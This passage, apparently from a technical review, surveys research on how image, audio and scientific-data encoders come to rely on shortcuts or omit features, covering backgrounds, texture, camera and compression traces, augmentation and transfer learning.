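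The images also differed. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit and the photograph occupy separate halves of the image, and the digit is always a zero or a one. Robinson and colleagues chose one of ten digits for each photograph and spread nine copies of it across the photograph. This made the digit more useful for matching views and also hid parts of the object.

### Small embeddings and imperfect augmentation

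Xue and colleagues analysed when a self-supervised encoder leaves out the feature that determines the class. They used the same linear model as for class collapse, in which the irrelevant features stand for backgrounds. The encoder has *p* outputs.

The first theorem concerns an encoder with *p* outputs, too few to represent every feature. One output represents the constant part of the data, which counts as having strength 1, and the features are ranked for the remaining outputs by their variance across images. Class and subclass have variances φ₁² and φ₂². With K features in total, each irrelevant feature appears in only one image in K − 2, so its variance is φₖ²/(K − 2). If φ₁² is not among the *p* largest strengths (including the constant), the minimiser with the smallest weights gives the class feature zero weight. Other minimisers keep the class feature, so minimising the loss does not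 require dropping it.

For example, an encoder might have four outputs, and the features might have variances of 1 for subclass, 0.64 for class, and 0.9 and 0.5 for two backgrounds. The constant and the three highest-variance features fill the outputs, so the encoder keeps the class and drops the weaker background. If that background's variance rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the encoder drops the class instead, even though the class feature has not changed. In simulations, gradient descent switched at the predicted point.

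Adding more outputs solves the problem in this model. Xue and colleagues also tested wider networks on CIFAR-10 images with two random bits added. As a width setting rose from 4 to 128, accuracy on the ten original classes rose from 34.4% to 76.7%. However, a wider network also has more overall capacity, and the table has no matching results without the random bits, so the gain may not come entirely from less suppression.

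Their other theorem describes a case where extra outputs do not help. Suppose there are so many possible backgrounds that almost every training image has its own, and augmentation slightly changes the class feature but leaves the background intact. The background then identifies each image perfectly, so the noisy class feature adds nothing. The minimiser with the smallest weights ignores the class however many outputs it has. In experiments on handwritten digits, larger embeddings (the encoder's outputs) reduced the damage from a few random bits but not from 15 bits.

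Adding labels can instead improve accuracy. On handwritten digits with random bits, a joint supervised and self-supervised loss raised accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%. On CIFAR-100 images with one random bit, the supervised contrastive loss used labels for the 20 groups, which did not distinguish the classes within a group. The self-supervised loss alone reached 52.3% accuracy on the groups, about 9 points below the supervised contrastive loss, but 34.1% on the 100 original classes, 6 points above it.

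### Self-supervised encoders on Waterbirds

Standard shortcut datasets are a harder test for self-supervised training, because the core feature is often small and the background large. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained SimSiam encoders from random weights on five such datasets, then fitted classification heads on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was 48.3% on Waterbirds, 77.5% on CelebA and 42.3% on a dataset of cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors.

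They contrast this with supervised learning, where retraining the head on balanced data often repairs a classifier. Much of the contrast comes from pretraining, though. When Kirichenko and colleagues' supervised encoders also started from random weights, they scored 53.9% on Waterbirds and 85.0% on CelebA. They were still ahead of the self-supervised encoders, but by much less than ImageNet-pretrained networks were. The SimSiam encoder also averaged only about 50–52% over all the Waterbirds test images. It had learned almost nothing about bird type on any background, so its low worst-group score is weak evidence about shortcuts.

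Hamidieh and colleagues trace the problem to augmentation. They trained classifiers to tell pairs of Waterbirds groups apart, then measured their error on augmented images. The error was 25.3% when the groups differed only in bird type and 11.2% when they differed only in background. Augmentation therefore obscured the bird more often than the background. They found the same ordering on the three other datasets they measured. The classifiers used CLIP features, so the errors may also reflect how well CLIP represents birds and backgrounds.

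A simplified model shows what this imbalance does to a contrastive encoder. Take four groups of equal size, and let augmentation link two images with strength *c* if they share both bird and background, *a* if they share only the background, *b* if they share only the bird and *d* if they share neither. The strengths of the two features in the representation then depend on

background: c + a − b − d
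bird: c + b − a − d

The background is stronger whenever *a* exceeds *b*, even though bird and background are independent in this model. This may explain why balancing the groups before self-supervised training did not reliably help. Showing rare groups more often raised worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by 19.4 points on a version of CIFAR-10 with coloured lines. However, the model does not explain why the encoder would lose the bird, because the bird's strength can remain positive, in which case a balanced head could still use it.

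Their remedy assumes that shortcuts are mainly in the later layers. It copies the encoder, removes the smallest weights from the copy's later layers, and trains the original to match the copy's representation of another view. This makes features that depend on the removed weights less useful for matching. With SimSiam and the best settings tried, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.3% on Waterbirds, from 77.5% to 83.1% on CelebA and from 42.3% to 79.6% on the cats and dogs. Hamidieh and colleagues did not measure where in the network the shortcuts were, and removing weights could also help by limiting the encoder in other ways.

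### How much comes from the objective and how much from augmentation

Self-supervised methods usually use strong augmentation, so their advantage over supervised training could come from the augmented images rather than the loss. Shi and colleagues controlled for this by giving all the methods the same augmentations on each dataset. Their autoencoder results also suggest that the loss matters, because autoencoders do not match augmented views and still kept most of the information about the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR. On ImageNet, Islam and colleagues found that stronger augmentation did not explain the gain from adding a self-supervised loss.

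The same augmentations have different effects under different losses, because in view matching they also determine which features help reduce the loss. For MNIST-CIFAR, Shi and colleagues augmented the digit and the photograph separately and then stacked them, so cropping could never remove the whole photograph. If they had cropped the stacked image, some views might have contained only the digit, and the photograph would have been less useful for matching. For the sprites, they left out colour changes because colour was one of the features they wanted to measure. Random recolouring would have weakened the shortcut for view matching.

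Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out the role of augmentation exactly for linear encoders. Suppose a feature has variance *v* across images and augmentation adds further variance *a* to it. With plenty of data, their solutions give each feature a score:

view matching: v / (v + a)
reconstruction: v / √(v + a)

The encoder keeps the highest-scoring features, up to the number of outputs it has. A core feature with v = 1 and a = 1 scores 0.5 under view matching and 0.71 under reconstruction. An irrelevant background with v = 100 scores lower than the core feature only if augmentation adds variance of more than 100 under view matching, or more than 19,900 under reconstruction. More images of the same kind do not change these scores. A supervised linear model, by contrast, learns to give the background no weight once it has enough data, whatever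 the augmentation, because the background does not help predict the label.

The theory covers backgrounds that are unrelated to the label, so it need not contradict Shi and colleagues' results. Labels help an encoder discard such irrelevant variation. But if the background predicts the label in training, a supervised encoder can learn to rely on it as a shortcut, and more data of the same kind will not correct this.

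Van Assel and colleagues also report that self-supervised methods were much more sensitive than supervised ones to corrupted images. Adding heavy fog to CIFAR-10 images made the classes much harder to distinguish in the representations of VICReg, a view-matching method, but not in those of a supervised network. Including light fog in the augmentations made VICReg's classes easier to distinguish. Their theory favours reconstruction over view-matching when the irrelevant variation is small.

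Other recent work also finds that augmentation has to suit the data. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) compared six sets of augmentations for SimCLR. The standard set gave the highest accuracy, and adding rotation, noise or random blank patches did not improve it. The paper explains that training without labels cannot compute the average representation of a class, so it uses the average over an image's augmented views instead. Good augmentations bring the two averages closer together. *Position* (2026), which argues that self-supervised learning still depends on human choices, reports that DINO, a self-distillation method, got worse when its training set grew to include more photographs that did not centre on one object. Two crops of such a photograph may show different things, so forcing their representations to agree can remove useful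 information.

Some broader comparisons cannot separate the two causes. *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?* (Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues, 2023) lists corruption errors of 70.5 to 76.0 for six self-supervised methods and 76.7 for a supervised network, but it took the supervised figure from an older paper and did not match the training. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) compared self-supervised pretraining with supervised training from scratch in 63 combinations of objective and dataset. Pretraining did better in only 29 of them with a linear probe on the frozen encoder, but in 42 when the pretrained weights were trained further. None of these datasets was built to contain a shortcut.

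Shi and colleagues used only one set of augmentations per dataset, so their results show that the objective matters under those augmentations, but not how large its effect would be under others. A cleaner test would train models with each objective on the same biased data under several sets of augmentations, changing cropping and colour one at a time.

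## Backgrounds, texture and camera traces in real images

Nobody controls how often an object appears with a given background in ordinary photographs, so researchers have to find a shortcut before they can measure its effect. The best-known evidence, from 2018 to 2020, shows that image classifiers rely on more than the object. Most of it cannot show whether a network failed to represent the object or represented it but made too little use of it.

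### Cows on beaches and animals at new sites

The standard example of a background shortcut is a network that cannot recognise a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrated this with three photographs of cows labelled by a commercial image tagger. The tagger gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for the photograph taken in a pasture. Its top five labels for one beach photograph included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. Its top five for the other included "mammal" but not "cow", so the output still contained some information about the animal.

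In the same paper, Beery and colleagues measured error rates on images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on images from ten sites in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.1% of new images from those sites and 41.0% of images from nine other sites. When they cropped the images to the animals and trained again, the error rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%.

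Cropping removed most of the scenery, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites as at familiar ones. The sites also differed in lighting, viewing angle and type of camera, so scenery explains only part of the failure. Nobody probed the network for information about the animals, so the experiment doesn't show whether its representation lacked that information.

### Texture and shape

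Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on images whose shape and texture indicated different classes. For an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, a ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant" and nearly all the rest to a lemur and a black swan. All other classes combined, including every kind of cat, received about 0.1%.

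ResNet-50 learned to rely on shape when it was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a repainted version of ImageNet in which texture no longer indicates the class. The architecture can therefore represent shape, but ordinary ImageNet training did not lead it to classify by shape. We can't tell from this result how much shape information the original representation contained, because the whole network was retrained rather than just its head. The figures are also for a network from 2018, not current encoders.

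### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the images into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. In one test set, each object's background came from another image of the same class, while in a second set it came from an image of a random class. Both sets contain the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background's class.

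A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The gap was 6–14 points across five pretrained networks, and 13–22 points for networks trained on only the nine broad classes. Preliminary tests did not support coarser labels or the amount of data as explanations for the larger gap.

Networks trained on images without the objects reached about 40–50% accuracy, against 11% by chance, so the backgrounds carried a lot of information about the class. Xiao and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's.

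Even so, the pretrained ResNet-50 classified three quarters of the objects correctly on random backgrounds, so it must have represented most of them. Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on ordinary photographs. More accurate networks tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, although they were also better at using background information.

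### Objects the network misses and objects it overrules

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) examined a network's internal workings to separate the two kinds of failure. They pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 260 backgrounds whose original objects they had removed, then ranked each pairing by how different the new object's class was from the original one. They measured this difference by comparing the weights that trained classifiers use for each class, so two birds are close together and a bird and a weapon are far apart.

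They tested 35 models, the newest from 2023, on about 954,000 of these images. Accuracy fell in every model as the mismatch grew, by 9–19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after they adjusted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cutout. CLIP followed the same trend. For a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural scenes, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew.

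For the internal analysis, Bersch and colleagues used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. It divides an image into patches and gathers information from them in an extra element, the class token, which determines the prediction. They applied the network's own classifier to each patch to see which class that patch indicated.

In "found but lost" errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the final prediction was wrong. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases, and typically came second. In "no detection" errors, few patches indicated the object, and the correct class was in the top five only 37% of the time.

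Most of the accuracy lost on distant backgrounds came from no-detection errors. A mismatched background therefore often kept the network from representing the object in a way its own classifier could use. A probe trained to detect the object might still find it, so these errors do not prove that the network erased the information.

The found-but-lost errors are more like cases of an ignored feature. Bersch and colleagues wrote a rule that decided when to replace the top answer with the runner-up, based on how close the two scores were and how tightly the supporting patches clustered. It corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. The rule raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points without changing the encoder, although they chose its settings on the same images.

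Background shortcuts may be a particular problem for classes with few training images, because those images often share a setting. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network on equal numbers of images per class and another on very unequal numbers. Heat maps of the image regions that supported each class were similar between the two networks for common classes, but much less so for rare ones. In one example, the support for "speedboat" came largely from the ocean. The comparison is only indirect evidence of background shortcuts, since two maps can differ for other reasons.

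### Swapping backgrounds during training

Background swapping can also be a remedy. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) first train a small network to separate objects from backgrounds, using a few hundred images with hand-labelled patches. A second network fills the hole each object leaves. They then train the classifier on objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the label.

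They tested the method on Waterbirds without any counterexamples and on two sets of generated images, one of four dog breeds and one of four types of vehicle. In the versions of the dog and vehicle tests shown here, the classes swap backgrounds between training and testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last three models classified the images without training on these datasets.

| Method | Waterbirds, no counterexamples | Dog breeds, hardest version | Vehicles |
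|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.4% | 51.3% | 9.5% |
| New head | 15.1% | 39.1% | 9.2% |
| Background swapping | 92.2% | 64.3% | 87.2% |
| CLIP | 31.5% | 79.9% | not reported |
| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 64.0% | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.6% | 73.8% | not reported |

The encoder may still have represented the birds even though a new head did poorly on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted their new heads to balanced images, but here neither the encoder nor the head had any counterexamples. Background swapping creates artificial counterexamples that both can learn from.

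The quality of the cutouts mattered more than the quality of the filled-in backgrounds. Filling the hole left by the bird with scrambled pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only about two points, but accuracy fell sharply when the hand-made labels were too narrow and left parts of the bird in the background.

SAM 3, which outlines objects, and Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, both date from late 2025. Their scores show that background problems persist in recent models but depend heavily on the task. CLIP did badly on Waterbirds but did better than every trained method on the hardest dog test. To explain the dog result, Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are common in CLIP's training data and that breeds have no strong link to these backgrounds. The word "waterbird" may also steer CLIP towards water, since it classifies by matching images to text. Qwen3-VL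 was told to ignore the background, and its Waterbirds score dropped significantly without that instruction. Neither Roder and Schweighofer nor Bersch and colleagues tested a leading commercial model from 2026.

### Background sounds

Sound recordings also have backgrounds, which overlap with the target sound instead of surrounding it. *SpurAudio* mixes target sounds, such as coughing, with unrelated backgrounds that are 8 decibels quieter, such as a vacuum cleaner. New clips have either the same backgrounds as the few labelled clips of their class or different ones, which may also occur with other classes.

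The table gives accuracy with five labelled clips per class for four large, frozen pretrained encoders. The nearest-average classifier averages the representations of each class's labelled clips and assigns a new clip to the class with the closest average. Label propagation also links similar unlabelled clips to one another and spreads the labels through those links.

| Encoder | Nearest average, same → changed backgrounds | Label propagation, same → changed backgrounds |
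|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 95.3% → 87.0% | 97.4% → 95.7% |
| AudioMAE | 93.1% → 80.0% | 97.5% → 95.1% |
| AST | 95.9% → 87.4% | 97.6% → 95.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.7% → 85.0% | 98.2% → 96.7% |

Both columns used the same encoders, so the representations still contained most of the information about the target sounds, but the nearest-average classifier failed to use it. One reason is that changing the background altered the length of a clip's vector more than its direction, and a distance-based classifier responds to both. Label propagation also had the advantage of using many test clips at once.

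Extra examples that share a background can strengthen the shortcut. With a small network and the nearest-average classifier, changing the backgrounds reduced performance by 2.3 points with one labelled clip per class and by 10.8 points with five.

### Traces of cameras and compression

Some shortcuts in photographs are almost invisible to people. JPEG compression discards fine detail in a way that depends on its settings, and cameras leave their own traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 47 encoders. They saved each ImageNet photograph with one of six JPEG settings and fitted linear probes to identify the setting. Some caption-trained encoders scored above 80%, compared with 17% by chance. Many supervised encoders also did well, while self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

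One test for camera traces masked the central 95% of each photograph so that its content gave little help in identifying the camera. Every caption-trained encoder identified the manufacturer with more than 20% accuracy, and some passed 30%, compared with 11% by chance. Some supervised encoders stayed below 20%, and no self-supervised encoder passed 30%.

These traces can affect the similarity between two images more than their content does. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each encoder to search a collection for the other photograph of the same subject. An encoder could be nearly perfect when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the matching photograph, yet fall below 85% when it came from the same type as the query. Caption-trained encoders were affected most. The first result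 shows that the encoder represented the scene well enough to find it, so the drop came from the camera traces.

### Why encoders learn these traces

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, attribute the traces to correlations in the training data. Photographs with captions about football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than those about plots of land. The researchers measured such associations with Cramér's V:

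V = √( χ² / (n(k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of images and k is the number of categories in whichever variable has fewer. χ² is the sum, over every combination of categories, of (actual count − expected count)² / expected count, where the expected count is the count if the variables were unrelated. V is 0 if the variables are unrelated and 1 if the variable with more categories completely determines the other. If two classes have 100 images each, and 75 images in one class and 25 in the other use a certain JPEG setting, then χ² is 50 and V is √(50/200) = 0.5.

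The association between class and JPEG setting, measured by V, was 0.047 in the usual ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in the larger version with about 21,000. Both values are weak, and with so many classes, chance would produce values of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. Encoders trained on the larger version carried stronger traces, but the two datasets also differ in size and labels.

Stojnić and colleagues avoided this problem with a controlled experiment. They defined 22 JPEG settings from 11 quality levels and two ways of storing colour, and randomly assigned one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each training image received its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. V is approximately equal to p, so they could raise the association from 0 to 1 by increasing p and train a new ResNet-50 at each level.

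At p = 0, a probe could identify the JPEG setting only slightly better than chance, so the architecture does not preserve these traces by itself. The probe's accuracy rose with p. The networks also encoded resizing, camera manufacturer and lens aperture better, although the experiment linked none of these to the classes. Learning one low-level shortcut therefore made the networks more sensitive to low-level traces in general.

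Strong correlation also damaged the representation of content. The researchers tested this by classifying each ordinary test image according to its nearest neighbours among ordinary training images. Weak correlations caused no noticeable loss, but accuracy fell further as the correlation grew stronger. When they compressed the test images by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose with p. Even at p = 1, about 45 classes shared each setting, so the network still needed the content to choose among them, much as Du's networks used a photograph to choose between the labels compatible with a digit.

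Comparing the network's layers suggests how this happens. Traces were easy to decode after the second of the five blocks, whichever data the network had trained on. In the deeper blocks, they became harder to decode after ordinary training but easier after training with a strong correlation.

Some of the content remained, however. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer to frozen encoders and trained it to hide the JPEG setting. For the network trained at p = 1, plots of two classes showed them almost completely mixed before the layer was added and better separated afterwards. A linear layer cannot add information about an image, so the encoder must have kept some of the difference between the two classes. The plots do not show how much it kept across all 1,000 classes.

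### Captions as labels

The same mechanism appears when captions replace class labels. Stojnić and colleagues used about 40 million captioned web images from LAION whose files recorded the camera settings. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and made three subsets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample, in which V between topic and camera settings was 0.255. For the second, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166.

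They trained encoders on each subset with CLIP's loss. Training on the subset with the strongest correlation consistently made camera and processing traces interfere more with judgements of content. Training on the one with the weakest correlation tended to reduce this interference and produced the encoders that recognised content best. Probes for the traces themselves gave less consistent results, so the interference is the main evidence.

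### Colour jitter, blur and greyscale

Augmentation can remove some of these traces before a network learns them. Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet using the standard augmentations, with and without added random colour changes (colour jitter), blur and greyscale conversion. For JPEG and resizing, interference is the difference in class accuracy between when images of the correct class share the test image's setting and when images of other classes do. For cameras, it is the change in how often an encoder finds a photograph's partner.

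| Measure | Standard augmentations | With jitter, blur and greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting, probe (chance 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Resizing, probe (chance 33.3%) | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Camera manufacturer, probe (chance 11.1%) | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| Interference from JPEG | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Interference from resizing | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Interference from camera type | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |
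| Class accuracy, nearest neighbours | 78.2% | 77.3% |

The added augmentations roughly halved the interference and lowered class accuracy by about one point. Blur alone reduced the processing traces but had little effect on the camera traces. Accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%, though training on greyscale images could help with sketches even if camera traces had no effect.

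These results help explain why self-supervised encoders carry weaker traces, since many of them train with similar augmentations. Ramos and colleagues also found weaker traces when they added such augmentations to caption training. Augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, a caption-trained encoder, encodes JPEG settings less strongly than related encoders even though it trains without heavy augmentation.

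Changes to an image that hide traces of compression do not necessarily hide the background. A lake, for example, is still easy to recognise after its colours change. In Roder and Schweighofer's Waterbirds test without counterexamples, adding colour jitter and two methods of mixing images lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%.

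## When a transferred representation is biased

Many people build a classifier by adapting an encoder that somebody else trained on other data. That earlier training can hurt performance on the new task in two ways. The encoder may lack a feature that the task needs, or it may still respond to a shortcut from the old data.

A missing feature does harm when three conditions hold. First, the new task needs a feature that the old training did not reward. Second, the encoder represents that feature poorly, so a new head cannot easily use it. Third, the user either freezes the encoder or has too few labelled examples for it to learn the feature.

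A shortcut can do harm even if the encoder represents everything the task needs. If the new data contain the same shortcut, the new head will learn to rely on it, as Shi and colleagues' biased heads did on MNIST-CIFAR. When the shortcut is absent from the new data, further training does not push the encoder to stop responding to it.

### Losses that raise accuracy on the old task

Training that fits the old labels better can make an encoder less useful for new ones. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with nine different losses. They then froze the encoders and fitted linear classifiers to eight other image datasets. They also measured how far each encoder separated the ImageNet classes:

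R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Here d_within is the average cosine distance between the representations of two images from the same class, and d_total is the average for any two images. R² is 0 if the images of a class are as spread out as images in general, and 1 if each class shrinks to a single point.

The table shows five of the nine losses. Label smoothing trains the network to have slightly less than full confidence in the correct label, the logit penalty penalizes large class scores, and cosine softmax scores each class by the angle between its weights and the representation.

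| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Foods, frozen | Car models, frozen | Pet breeds, frozen | Eight datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.60 | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
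| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine losses, but its frozen encoder performed best on most of the other datasets. Greater class separation was associated with lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93).

Accuracy on the old task can also stay the same while transfer gets worse. Cosine softmax has a temperature that controls how far training separates the classes. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but lowered accuracy on car models from 38.6% to 25.7%. At 0.01, ImageNet accuracy was only 74.9%, but accuracy on car models was 62.9%.

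Accuracy fell much less on pet breeds than on cars, probably because training on ImageNet's labels already teaches the encoder the distinctions this task requires. Of the 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes. When Kornblith and colleagues fitted new heads for the original ImageNet classes on 40,000 images, the encoders that separated the classes more were more accurate. Strong class separation therefore hurts only when the new task requires different distinctions.

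Fine-tuning removed most of the differences, and the averages for all nine losses were between 85.1% and 86.4%. However, two losses stayed 5 to 6.5 points behind cross-entropy on a dataset of scenes. The results fit the condition about freezing well, but they are weaker evidence of suppression because they compare the losses with one another and not with an untrained network.

### Features that a single training run leaves out

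An encoder can also lack features that another run of the same training would have found. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, explain why performance on the old task would not reveal this. Let C(Φ) be the lowest loss that a linear head can reach on a representation Φ. A second representation Ψ adds something useful to Φ if joining the two lowers that loss:

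C(Φ ∪ Ψ) < C(Φ)

If both encoders reach the lowest possible loss on the old task, combining them cannot reduce that loss. A new task has a different lowest possible loss, so each encoder may have useful information that the other lacks.

Zhang and Bottou tested this by training several ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then concatenated the networks' representations and fitted linear probes on the result for other tasks.

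| Encoder | Parameters | ImageNet | Wildlife species | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One network four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten trained separately, then joined | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

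The four separate networks matched the wide network on ImageNet and beat it by nearly 8 points on wildlife, with a quarter of the parameters. They also beat four networks of the same design trained as a single model. In that model, one member contributed nearly all of the performance, and the members' ImageNet accuracies differed by as much as 73 points. Gradient starvation would produce this pattern, because the members share a loss and one successful member shrinks the gradient for the rest.

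Some of the benefit of joining networks may come from averaging out random errors rather than from new features. Joining four networks raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 2.6 points, even though extra features should matter little there. But another experiment suggests that training does drop features. Zhang and Bottou saved five copies of one network at different points in a single training run with a large learning rate, then joined them. On tasks with only one or five examples per class, the joined copies did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single copy.

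Weight decay can make the omissions worse. A ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 reached 94.9% accuracy with weight decay and 91.4% without it. Probes for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 scored 29.2% on the encoder trained with weight decay and 49.7% on the encoder trained without it.

A representation can miss useful features even when it is trained without labels. Joining separately trained self-supervised encoders also improved linear probes on all four datasets that Zhang and Bottou tried. A self-supervised objective rewards different features than labels do, but a single training run may not learn all of them.

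Yunis repeated the comparison by training networks on small ImageNet images and probes on CIFAR-100. A wide ResNet-18 scored 25.1%, while ten ordinary ones trained from different random seeds and joined together scored 29.8% with fewer parameters in total. Projected gradient descent, which had helped on MNIST-CIFAR, scored 30.4%, barely above the result from different seeds. A more direct penalty raised a new network's loss when its pattern of similarities between images matched an earlier network's. Ten networks trained this way scored 35.7%.

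The penalty did not help in language modelling. Yunis trained small Transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Averaging the predictions of six ordinary networks gave a lower loss on Wikipedia than one wider network, although the wider network did slightly better on the stories. No penalty or reweighting clearly improved on the six networks' loss of 7.68. Penalizing similar representations gave 7.69 to 7.72. Penalizing similar predictions, or giving extra weight to words that earlier networks had predicted badly or with little confidence, gave 7.65 to 7.69. These differences are about as large as those between repeated runs.

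Yunis found that the penalised language models had dissimilar representations but still behaved alike, with similar gradients of their prediction losses. The test may also have been too hard to reveal differences between the methods. All the networks predicted the Wikipedia text poorly, since a loss of 7.68 is what a model would get by choosing evenly among about 2,200 words or word parts.

### Encoders trained to measure one thing

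Scientific data offer a clearer test of what one set of labels leaves out, because researchers often want several measurements from the same object. In *Toward a foundation model for forest point clouds*, Yue, Puliti and colleagues (2026) used laser scans, which record a forest as a cloud of points in space. They trained the same type of encoder on four labelled tasks: separating individual trees, naming a tree's species, estimating its age, and marking each point as ground, wood or leaf. They also trained one encoder by self-distillation on unlabelled scans. They then froze each encoder and trained new heads for the tasks it had not learned.

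| Encoder trained on | Ground, wood or leaf (overlap score) | Separating trees (detection score) | Species (accuracy) | Age (typical error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled scans | 84.2 | 38.7 | 72.8% | 29.1 years |
| Ground, wood or leaf | – | – | 68.8% | 30.9 years |
| Separating trees | – | – | 70.1% | 30.6 years |
| Species | 82.2 | 22.4 | – | 30.8 years |
| Age | 79.5 | 24.6 | 70.9% | – |

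The self-supervised encoder did best on every task, but most of its leads were small, except in separating trees, where it was 14 points ahead. The encoders trained on species and age labels had received only scans of single trees, so neither their labels nor their inputs required them to represent where one tree ends and its neighbour begins.

The self-supervised encoder also had far more training data, about 33 billion points from 160 square kilometres of forest, while the age encoder had 1,250 trees. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the advantage came from the training objective. The encoders trained on species or age did better than the self-supervised encoder when the new task was to mark points as ground, wood or leaf and labels were scarce.

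A quantity missing from the labels can also survive almost intact. Zhang, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Effective Graph Neural Representation of Chain Architectures of Block Copolymers*, studied molecules made of two kinds of block, A and B, joined into chains or branching trees. In a melt of such molecules, the blocks stay mixed until the repulsion between A and B reaches a critical strength, (χN)\*. A pattern then forms, and the number *k*\* describes how fine it is. For each arrangement of blocks, theory gives a curve F(x) whose lowest point x\* determines both quantities:

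(χN)\* = F(x\*) / 2 and k\* = √x\*

Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder to predict only (χN)\*, the height of the minimum, and then tested it on *k*\*, which depends on the position of the minimum. With 80,000 labelled molecules, a linear head on the frozen encoder predicted *k*\* with an average error of 3.7%. A head with two hidden layers reduced the error to 1.2%, so the representation contained information about *k*\* that a linear head could not extract.

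The labels did not include *k*\*, but it depends on the same curve as the labeled quantity, so an encoder that represents the curve well enough to predict that quantity has much of what it needs to predict *k*\*. This resembles the object recognition networks that represent an object's position without being trained to report it. It is not evidence that an encoder would also retain an unrelated property.

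### Too few labels to relearn a feature

A user who has enough new labels can train the encoder further instead of depending on what it already represents. Yue and colleagues' results for tree age show how many labels are enough. The table gives the typical error in years for the self-supervised encoder, both frozen and fine-tuned, and for a network trained from random weights.

| Labelled trees | Frozen, linear head | Fine-tuned | From random weights |
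|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 32.4 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| 125 | 31.3 | 33.0 | 33.9 |
| 250 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| 625 | 29.7 | 21.6 | 24.1 |
| 1,250 | 29.1 | 19.7 | 19.3 |

With 62 trees, the frozen encoder was much better than either alternative. More labels barely improved it, which suggests that a linear head needs few labels to extract most of what it can. With 250 or more trees, fine-tuning was better, and with 1,250, pretraining no longer reduced the error.

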